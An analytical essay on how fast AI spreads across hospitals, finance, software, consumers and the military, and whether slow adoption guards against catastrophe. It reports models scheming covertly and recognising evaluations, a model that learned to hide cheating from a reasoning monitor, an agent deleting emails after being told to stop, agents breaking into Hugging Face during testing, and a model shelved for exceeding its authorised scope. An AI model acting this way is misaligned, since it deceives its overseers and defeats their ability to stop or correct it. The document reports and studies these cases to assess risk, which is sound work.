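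Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to measure how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, September 2025). They then trained the models to reason about rules against deception before acting, and the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

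This improvement is less reassuring because the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being evaluated. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this, and more common when they made them less aware. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognizing the tests. In one experimental training run, the share of cases showing this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The true share could be higher, because these counts include only what a model writes down.

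A test for deception is much less useful if deceptive models can recognize it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that an honest model always passes. If the test catches nine out of ten deceptive models, a pass lowers the chance of deception to about 1%. If most deceptive models recognize the test and it catches only one in ten, a pass only lowers the chance to about 9%. Repeating the test adds little, since a model that recognized it once will probably recognize it again.

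The problem continued in 2026. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Anthropic gave Apollo an early version to test. According to Anthropic's report on the model, it showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

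These results weaken the evidence for safety, but they provide little evidence of danger and don't show that the models have hidden aims. Many tests are artificial enough that a person would recognize them too, and a model that mentions a test might have behaved just as well without noticing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", which developers should work on before and after release. They argue that better AI also helps detect deception, and that defenders have a big advantage because they can examine the system's internals.

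There is some evidence that early failures can be found. Anthropic's researchers found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognizing tests. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, which probably gave them a more accurate picture of it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one AI model to read the written reasoning of another. This caught much more cheating on programming tasks than looking at the second model's actions alone.

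But Baker and colleagues also found that when they penalized the model for reasoning about cheating, it eventually learned to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. Developers can find faults by monitoring a model's reasoning, but if they train the model to satisfy the monitor, they may lose the ability to detect those faults.

Real work also has an advantage over artificial tests, which a deceptive AI might recognize and behave well in. An AI that renews prescriptions for actual patients has no test to recognize. To avoid being caught, a deceptive system would have to tell minor jobs from important ones and behave well until it was given an important one. That may not be difficult for a system that can read its own instructions and permissions.

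The AI Futures Project accepts that control methods are valuable while AI is close to human ability, because they buy time to find something better, but doubts that they will work on much more capable systems. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency that has good computer security but still has to worry about whether its own staff are working for the enemy. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to become that capable, so the two sides disagree more about how capable future systems will be than about today's control methods.

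Slow adoption matters here mainly because it gives AI developers and research groups more time to improve detection.

### Many institutions, one model

Robotaxis are also an example of many copies of a system failing together. Waiting at a junction can be a sensible precaution for one car but block a city when hundreds do it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in the streets and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that the cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. The outage produced so many requests at once that the answers came late.

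The same can happen to institutions that depend on one model. Suppose each of 100 hospitals uses an AI that fails badly on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about one hospital has a failure on an average day, and its neighbours can take its patients. Ten or more would fail together less than once in ten million days. If all 100 share a model that fails everywhere at once, the average number of failures is the same, but they all fall on one day in 100, when no unaffected hospital is left to take patients.

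Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when many applications rely on the same model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. This is one of their reasons for opposing policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few developers.

Buying AI systems from different developers may help less than it seems to. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A hospital that uses a second AI to check the first may therefore get the same wrong answer from both.

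Slow adoption offers less protection when a developer updates every copy of a model at once. Even if hospitals install the model gradually over 20 years, a fault in a central update reaches all of them on the same day. A similar failure occurred in conventional software in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals, airlines and emergency call centers. Its customers had signed up over many years, but the faulty file was available for less than an hour and a half. The company has since released such updates in stages. AI developers would also have to do this for a fault found at the first sites to be corrected before it reached the rest.

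### A release that testing stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model, before its planned public release in October. It did so because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

This is good evidence that developers sometimes find faults in time and give up a valuable product because of them. The possibility that models know they are being tested does not weaken this evidence much either. A model might pass a test because it recognized the test, but it is unlikely to fail for that reason, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

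However, the developer, OpenAI, applied the test. Any hospitals, courts or power companies that would have adopted the model were protected by OpenAI's decision rather than by their own caution. Another developer with a similar model and less money to spare might have released it.

When a developer shelves a release, customers can't use the model, but it stays on the developer's own computers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during an evaluation, not while working for a customer.

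## Fast adoption in software, finance and consumer products

Hospitals, courts and power companies are among the most careful users of AI. The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at such institutions, and argues that the fastest users will determine how quickly AI spreads. If that is right, a hospital's caution is weak evidence about the danger to everyone else.

### The most aggressive adopters

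The AI Futures Project considers sepsis alarms and criminal risk scores outdated examples from the 2010s, when AI seemed useful for little else. It thinks doctors, software companies and the White House have since started using language models directly, bypassing careful institutions.

The White House is the most doubtful example. In April 2025 several news outlets reported that the Trump administration might have used AI to set its new tariffs. The formula made little sense, but four popular AI models recommended it when people asked them how to calculate tariffs. The administration denied using AI and did not explain who had done the calculation. The story is unproven, but it shows why hours of use can be a poor measure of influence, since a staff member could have got the rates from a chatbot in one short session.

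Fast adopters of a technology also affect people who don't use it. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a government whose archives still resist using computers, but whose leader won office partly through his skill with Twitter. The group expects AI to matter mostly through its use by AI developers, governments and armed forces, and cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

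Its example of carelessness is Grok's "MechaHitler" episode. Late on July 7, 2025, xAI, Grok's developer, made a change that brought back old instructions on how to interpret posts on X. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Turkey blocked some access to Grok and that Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. xAI removed the old code and published the chatbot's new instructions. It released its next model the day after the shutdown.

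xAI found and repaired this fault much faster than Waymo repaired its cars' trouble with roadworks. But no regulator had to approve the original change or Grok's return, whereas Cruise needed permits for its robotaxis and lost them. Uber and Cruise were both aggressive, and neither still runs its own self-driving cars. Aggressive companies therefore don't always set the pace. They are most likely to do so where they can release a product to millions of people without anyone's permission.

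Grok also had little authority. It could publish offensive posts, but nobody had let it prescribe drugs or run a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept everything the AI Futures Project says about Grok and still expect slow adoption for the most consequential tasks.

### Code that arrives with an update

Programmers have adopted AI especially fast. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 62% of programmers already used AI to help write code. It also cites a claim by the company that makes the code editor Cursor that the editor's million daily users generate almost a billion lines of code a day. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its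 products and systems in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025.

Both companies sell AI and measured these shares themselves. The shares also cover only code, and programmers spend much of their time deciding what to build and checking that it works.

The evidence that programmers produce more useful software is weaker. In a study that MIT Sloan summarized in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. In a randomized trial by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. AI tools have improved much since that trial. The gap between coding activity and releases still fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speeding up one step of a process moves the delay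 to another.

Safety-critical sectors can receive AI-written code without adopting AI. A hospital buys its patient-records software, and a water company buys the program that controls its pumps. If the suppliers' programmers use AI, the AI-written code arrives with the next update. A hospital could ban chatbots and still depend on such code, and researchers would not learn this by surveying its doctors.

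When AI writes a supplier's code, it has no delegated authority, because its work is done before anyone installs the program. Engineers can test a finished program in advance, which they can't do with everything a chatbot might say. But if AI triples the amount of code and people spend the same number of hours on review, each line gets a third as much review time. Faults per line would have to fall by two thirds to keep the total number of faults the same. Suppliers can also use AI to look for faults, so the software that reaches hospitals could become either safer or more dangerous.

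### Finance adopts quickly but delegates little

Banks and insurers have adopted AI quickly despite strict supervision. The best recent evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the mix of firms and the questions changed between surveys, and that the results describe only the firms that answered.

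Most of these firms have given AI little authority. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 80% had deployed AI agents, but mostly to recommend actions that people then approved and carried out. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy, or about two of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions. Fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve decisions about customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

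A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, suggests almost the opposite. It found agents at 62% of financial firms, and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The two surveys probably used different definitions of autonomy. An agent that sorts customers' emails without asking has some autonomy, but far less than one that moves customers' money.

It is also unclear whether autonomy is increasing. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported that 2% of AI uses in the British regulators' 2024 survey involved fully autonomous decisions. That figure is not directly comparable with the 2% in 2026, which counts firms rather than uses of AI.

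Finance adopted AI quickly despite heavy regulation, so regulation alone can't explain why other sectors are slow. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 33.9% of American finance and insurance firms used AI in May 2026, compared with about 14% in retail, which has much lighter supervision. Finance already worked with digital records, and a bank can correct many of its mistakes by paying the money back, while a doctor often has neither advantage.

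Regulation still seems to matter for particular tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) compares AI use in each occupation with the rate predicted from the nature of the work. The predicted rate for medical secretaries is 61%, but only 16.8% use AI. The paper points to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in work of this kind. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, who have fewer such worries, 49% use AI, about twice the predicted rate.

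Financial traders are also used to automation. They let simpler programs buy and sell on their own long before the Flash Crash of 2010, so their reluctance to give AI agents the same authority may last only until agents seem dependable enough.

In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI agents at different institutions might react to similar information and make price swings worse, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). 凤凰网 also describes Wharton School simulations in which AI traders came to manipulate prices without communicating, because each kept responding to what the others did.

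Dependence on a few suppliers is a risk even if people make every trade. Outside companies provide 53% of the AI systems that the British firms consider most important. Three cloud companies account for 79% of the firms' reported relationships with suppliers of computing power. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. A bad update at one supplier could make several banks miscalculate their risks at the same time.

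Human approval may not remain the main safeguard. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that involving a person in every action an AI agent takes was unlikely to be realistic. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that she signalled a need for new rules designed for AI. The Bank also expects better AI to force financial firms to update their software more often, and each update can disrupt services.

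### Consumers and their agents

Consumers can adopt AI without approval from a purchasing committee or a regulator. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. In May 2026, Google reported more than a billion monthly users for AI Mode, which answers search queries with AI, and more than 900 million for its Gemini apps. Some AI Mode users did not really choose to adopt AI, because Google added the feature to a search engine they already used.

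Most consumers use chatbots for answers, but some have begun to let agents act for them. In July 2025 OpenAI released an agent that can use websites and read the email and calendar of users who connect them. The user must approve any purchase. OpenClaw, a free program that became popular in early 2026, can have much wider access to its user's messages and files. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, said her OpenClaw agent began deleting her emails and kept going after she messaged it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

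One person at home can give an agent this much authority in a few minutes, whereas in a hospital several people would have to agree first. It is unclear how many people have done so at home. The FCA is preparing for agents that handle customers' money, and has received applications to test several such payment systems. It also plans to make financial firms report near-misses with AI as well as major incidents, which could reveal faults before they do much harm.

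### How much people use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to figures like these by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* discusses a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. Those users were mainly curious early adopters, and two months is too short for anyone to have reorganized their work around ChatGPT. ChatGPT apparently needed roughly another year to reach 200 million users.

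Data on American businesses support the reply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports that the share had risen only to about 22% by the end of July. Among the firms that used AI, 57% used it in no more than three functions, and two thirds used it only to assist people with tasks. Just 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI.

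These figures depend heavily on how the Census Bureau words its question. Until November 2025 it asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the answers that the employment-weighted share of firms using AI was 11% and falling. The Bureau then asked about use in "any business function", and the weighted share was 32%. Firms can't have changed that much in a few weeks, so most of the jump must come from the wording, and combining the two series would wrongly suggest that use had tripled.

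Some other surveys show much faster growth. Human Progress' *Regional businesses are adopting AI without widespread layoffs* describes regional surveys in which more than 60% of service firms used AI in 2026, up from 40% a year earlier, though usually only a small share of their workers used it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of firms that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. Owners who join such a programme are probably keener on new technology than most.

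Workers' own reports show steady growth from a low level.

| American adults | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use generative AI at all (August 2024, May 2026) | 45% | 62% |
| Used it for work in the past week, as a share of employed adults | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours in which people use it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours it saves, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The last three rows, from FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, cover the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. Averaged over all workers, 6.3% is about two and a half hours in a 40-hour week. At the same rate of growth, AI would assist with a quarter of working hours by about 2032. That is fast by historical standards, but most work would still be done without AI for years.

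Even keen users rely on AI for only part of their jobs. The St. Louis Fed researchers found that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but that fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who do them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that only about a quarter of users use AI every day.

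The reply is a strong account of the economy, where the average user matters, but a weaker account of risk, because averages hide how much the largest organizations use AI. Weighting American firms by employment raises the share that use AI from 18% to 32%. In the British survey, ten firms accounted for 62% of the AI systems that the industry rated most important. A small bank that doesn't use AI does little to protect the financial system if the largest banks depend on it.

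A developer can also turn light use into heavy use with one decision, without users first changing their habits. When ChatGPT's users had to select its "thinking" models from a menu, hardly any did. GPT-5 then began to choose the model automatically, and the guide acknowledges that this dramatically increased use of the thinking models.

### Catastrophic harm and bounded harm

A technology can harm many people without causing anywhere near a million deaths. If a billion people used chatbots and one in a million died each year because of bad advice, that would be 1,000 deaths a year, a thousandth of the threshold. To reach a million deaths in a year, bad advice would have to kill one user in 1,000, and somebody would almost certainly notice long before the rate got that high. Separate mistakes by a consumer product are therefore unlikely to cause a catastrophe, however many people use it.

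Agents are more worrying because many of them could fail together. If one developer's agents had access to 100 million people's accounts, a bad update or one weakness could expose all those accounts on the same day. The harm would still depend on what the accounts give access to. Attackers could steal money or delete data, but most people's email can't be used to control anything that could kill large numbers of people.

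Financial AI could cause enormous losses, and a crisis can ruin people who own no shares. But regulators can halt trading, and governments can rescue banks, as they did in 2008. A financial collapse would need to set off something worse, such as a war or famine, to kill a million people.

Of the three sectors, software is the most plausible route to catastrophe, because power grids and hospitals run on it. A fault that shut down many of them for weeks could kill far more people than a chatbot's bad advice could. But the fault would have to get past suppliers' tests, and operators' manual controls and backups would also have to fail. Software is also the field in which AI developers use AI to build more AI.

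Offices and shops matter more for the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Slow adoption there protects against this loss for now, because an economy in which AI assists with 6.3% of working hours still depends on its workers.

### What 272 experts fear

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries which risks worried them and which sectors were most vulnerable. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts in that area estimated the harm over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

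The study's definition of catastrophe includes events that cause more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina would qualify because of its financial losses, though it killed fewer than 2,000 people. A severe market crash caused by AI would also qualify, even if it involved no irreversible loss of control over AI.

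The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organizations and governments took no further precautions. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems and 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates as if the risks were independent, which would give at least an 85% chance that one or more of the 18 caused a catastrophe. The risks overlap and probably rise and fall together, and nobody asked the experts for a combined figure.

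The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable of 14 sectors across most risks. Health care also scored highly, mainly for loss of privacy, discrimination and too much reliance on AI. This ranking supports the AI Futures Project's objection, since information and finance are also two of the sectors where American firms use AI most. However, one expert chose these sectors because they had built AI deeply into their decisions, so the ranking may partly reflect adoption itself. It also describes where harm would occur, which may differ from where the AI is used. For example, a bank could be attacked with an AI that no bank uses.

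The percentages are best read as a measure of the experts' concern. The experts specialize in AI risk and have no record as forecasters. Many volunteered, and each expert rated only risks in their own areas. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. As few as 34 people rated some of the risks. The ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, because a general tendency to worry would raise all the percentages.

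One of the 24 risks, competition, is similar to the AI Futures Project's argument about aggressive adopters. In this risk, developers or states race to build and deploy AI and release unsafe systems as a result. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, but only about 7% if governments and organizations took practical, affordable precautions. That was one of the largest falls in the study, so the experts seem to think the most aggressive adopters can be restrained. The study did not specify the precautions, so the experts may have imagined different ones.

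## The armed forces, which the argument leaves out

Armed forces are safety-critical organizations too, because their mistakes kill people, but unlike hospitals they have rivals who may use a new technology against them if they wait to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from *AI as Normal Technology* on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics that need a deeper analysis. That is a fair limit for one essay, but it leaves the most destructive weapons out of an argument about catastrophe, along with the organizations that have the most reason to adopt AI quickly.

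### Why countries raced for nuclear weapons but not nuclear power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an arms race as a contest in which competitors deploy ever more powerful AI without enough oversight, so careless competitors beat careful ones. Steamboat owners, mining companies and meatpackers could once compete this way because workers and customers bore much of the cost of accidents. Those races ended when regulators made the companies bear it.

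No regulator has that power over countries, but Narayanan and Kapoor think civilian AI hardly needs one, because a country that lets its hospitals use unsafe AI mainly harms its own people. They compare this with nuclear technology. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, which local fear of accidents held back in many places. They concede that a government could in theory accept accidents at home to help its AI industry win, but in 2025 they saw no sign of this. In their view, the United States and China were competing to develop models, not to use them recklessly.

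An accident in one country can harm others, as when fallout from Chernobyl spread across much of Europe in 1986. But the Soviet Union's bad reactors gave Sweden no reason to build worse ones itself, whereas an army has a reason to copy a rival's better weapon.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an army loses 1 through accidents if it rushes a weapon into service. If only one army has the weapon, it gains 3 and its rival loses 3. If both have it, these effects cancel out. An army that rushes therefore has a net gain of 2 if its rival waits, and loses 1 instead of 3 if its rival also rushes. Each army does better to rush whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both waited than if both rushed. For hospitals in two countries, the gain and loss of 3 are close to zero, so only the accidents and the ordinary benefits matter.

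If each accident counted as a loss of 4 instead of 1, each army would do better to wait. Military accidents can harm the side that causes them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Commanders therefore have their own reasons for caution, and whether they race depends on how they weigh accidents against delay.

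### American orders to move faster

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The statement appears in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. A new board can waive any requirement not set by law. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

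Thirty days is enough to test a model on thousands of office tasks, but learning how it behaves in rare emergencies takes far longer. The next model may arrive before anyone finishes that work.

President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders them and the military to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for their use. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. It would be the first new command since Space Command in 2019.

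These decisions explicitly follow the logic of a race. When others called for a slowdown in AI development that month, the Pentagon's top AI officer replied that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

Hegseth has also made delay count as a risk in approving weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes his September order on weapons that shoot down drones. Commanders must weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a weapon, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days, and one service may not repeat another's safety review unless a change creates new risk. The order did not change the rules on using these weapons. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a corrected copy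 in November, so details may have changed. Counting delay as a risk makes sense for a base that drones are attacking now, but it is harder to justify for a system whose worst failure could start a war.

### Two million users in the office

The most visible result so far is the use of AI for office work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. The AI Futures Project noted that in its *AI 2027* scenario such contracts did not come until late 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks.

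GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main chatbot platform, had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). By September, more than 2 million people used it in one week, about two thirds of the 3 million military and civilian staff who have access. Constantin calls the June figure "daily users", but other reports of the same number don't, and none of the counts measures how much each person used it.

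Few hospitals have adopted anything this quickly, but some of the military's uses are ordinary. Officials have boasted of using the platform to write reports to Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). A bad report can mislead lawmakers, but that is far less harmful than a million deaths. Office use matters more as preparation for other uses, because it puts the models on military networks and gets staff used to relying on them.

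### Advice on whom to attack

Decision support is more dangerous, even when a person makes the final choice. Maven, the Pentagon's best-known system of this kind, combines data from many sensors and picks out objects in it. In February 2024 an American official told Bloomberg that the military had used Maven's image recognition to find targets for air strikes in the Middle East.

Other accounts of AI in targeting are harder to confirm. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It also reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database that helps analysts. If the officers were right, human approval did little to protect people.

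Hegseth's strategy would give AI a larger role. One of its seven main projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents that help run battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. It is unclear from this phrase whether an agent would only prepare the attack or also carry it out.

Commanders who ask such systems for advice may get aggressive answers. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of invented countries in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model chose to use nuclear weapons. These models are old and the crises were artificial, so the results don't show how often today's systems would escalate, but they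 do show why an army would need to test such systems on crises.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times. This measures how much the war depends on drones, not how much authority AI has. People fly most of the drones by remote control. Some use AI to steer the last part of the flight after jamming cuts the pilot's signal, but the pilot has usually already picked the target.

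Statistics on autonomous weapons also depend on disputed definitions. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what the term means in Pentagon policy. Some defensive guns on warships have long been able to detect and shoot at incoming missiles without a human decision. A drone that searches a town for people to attack has far more ways to make a mistake, but both might count as autonomous.

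A faulty drone could kill many people but is very unlikely to kill a million. Large numbers of autonomous weapons, however, could cause a catastrophe by setting off a wider war. If two armies let their weapons return fire without human approval, one mistaken shot could start an exchange before any officer understood what was happening, much as trading programs reacted to one another in the Flash Crash. Unlike in a market, no one could halt both sides or undo the damage.

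### What outsiders know about China

Western researchers know much less about military AI in China, and most of what they know comes from purchasing records. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University, examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and estimated that China's armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, including systems for intelligence analysis and autonomous vehicles. In 2025 Reuters found Chinese military tenders that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

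Tenders and contracts show what an army wants to buy and what it has ordered, but not whether the equipment works or how much authority officers give it. This uncertainty alone can drive a race, because a planner who can't see how careful a rival is may assume the worst. In NSPM-11, Trump states that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but the published memorandum gives no evidence for this.

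American policy is partly secret too. Hegseth's January strategy has a classified annex, and Trump ordered another for NSPM-11. The public documents are good evidence of what leaders want but contain little about which systems American forces use in combat.

### What still slows military AI

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before use, but it doesn't ban them. NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach.

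Weaker rules cover military AI more generally. In 2021 the Pentagon set out six principles for responsible AI, including continued monitoring of systems in use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later surveyed officials from 10 of more than 300 AI projects, as reported in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, but four said their project's requirements weren't in line with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The unit that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to generalize from, and some were at an early stage.

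Independent testing has also shrunk. The Pentagon's test office oversaw between 237 and 266 weapons programmes a year from 2021 to 2024, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The number then fell sharply within a year. Some programmes left the list for good reasons, such as finished tests or cancellation. But remaining staff told the GAO that they had to cover more programmes, often outside their expertise. The GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, though it did not identify a case.

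Procurement is still slow. The GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon continues to struggle to deliver technology quickly and within budget, with delays in some of its costliest programmes. These delays offer little safety. A weapon does no harm before it is delivered, but a factory delay doesn't find faults in its software, and the Pentagon has been losing the people who find those faults.

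Some rules have loosened, but MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026, Pentagon developers have had to treat AI-written code as unverified, and that a person must approve any AI-made change to safety-critical functions. Congress can also set requirements that Hegseth's board cannot waive. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* advises the Pentagon's programme managers on how to meet both the strategy's deadlines and the binding terms of the 2026 defence act.

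AI companies have tried to set their own limits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued. His January strategy had already called for contracts that allow "any lawful use". NSPM-11 goes further and requires that no company be able to switch off or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. A company can still refuse to sell, but the government can penalize it and turn to other suppliers.

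### AI in a nuclear crisis

Military AI could most directly cause a million deaths through nuclear weapons, even without the authority to launch them. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and less from a submarine near the coast. After officers confirm a warning, a president may have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch before the missiles arrive.

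In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with many more. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

Better AI might have recognized the reflections and might give leaders more time to think. But real attacks would still be extremely rare, so most alarms could still be false. Suppose an attack comes on one day in 100,000, and a warning system never misses one but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. About 99% of its alarms are then false. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, about 91% of alarms are still false. A false alarm would then come only about once in 27 years, so most officers would never have seen one, and they might find it harder than Petrov did to doubt the alarm. There is also no record of real nuclear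 attacks against which to check the system.

AI could also shorten the time for deciding whether to launch, even if it isn't part of the warning system. If one country's AI became good at finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, a rival might fear losing its weapons in a first strike. The rival would then have more reason to launch as soon as it received a warning. Public evidence doesn't show how close any country is to having this capability, and a country that had it would keep it secret.

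In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify compliance. A month earlier, Biden's administration had set a broader rule for American agencies, requiring them to keep a human involved in actions critical to informing a president's nuclear decision as well as those critical to carrying it out.

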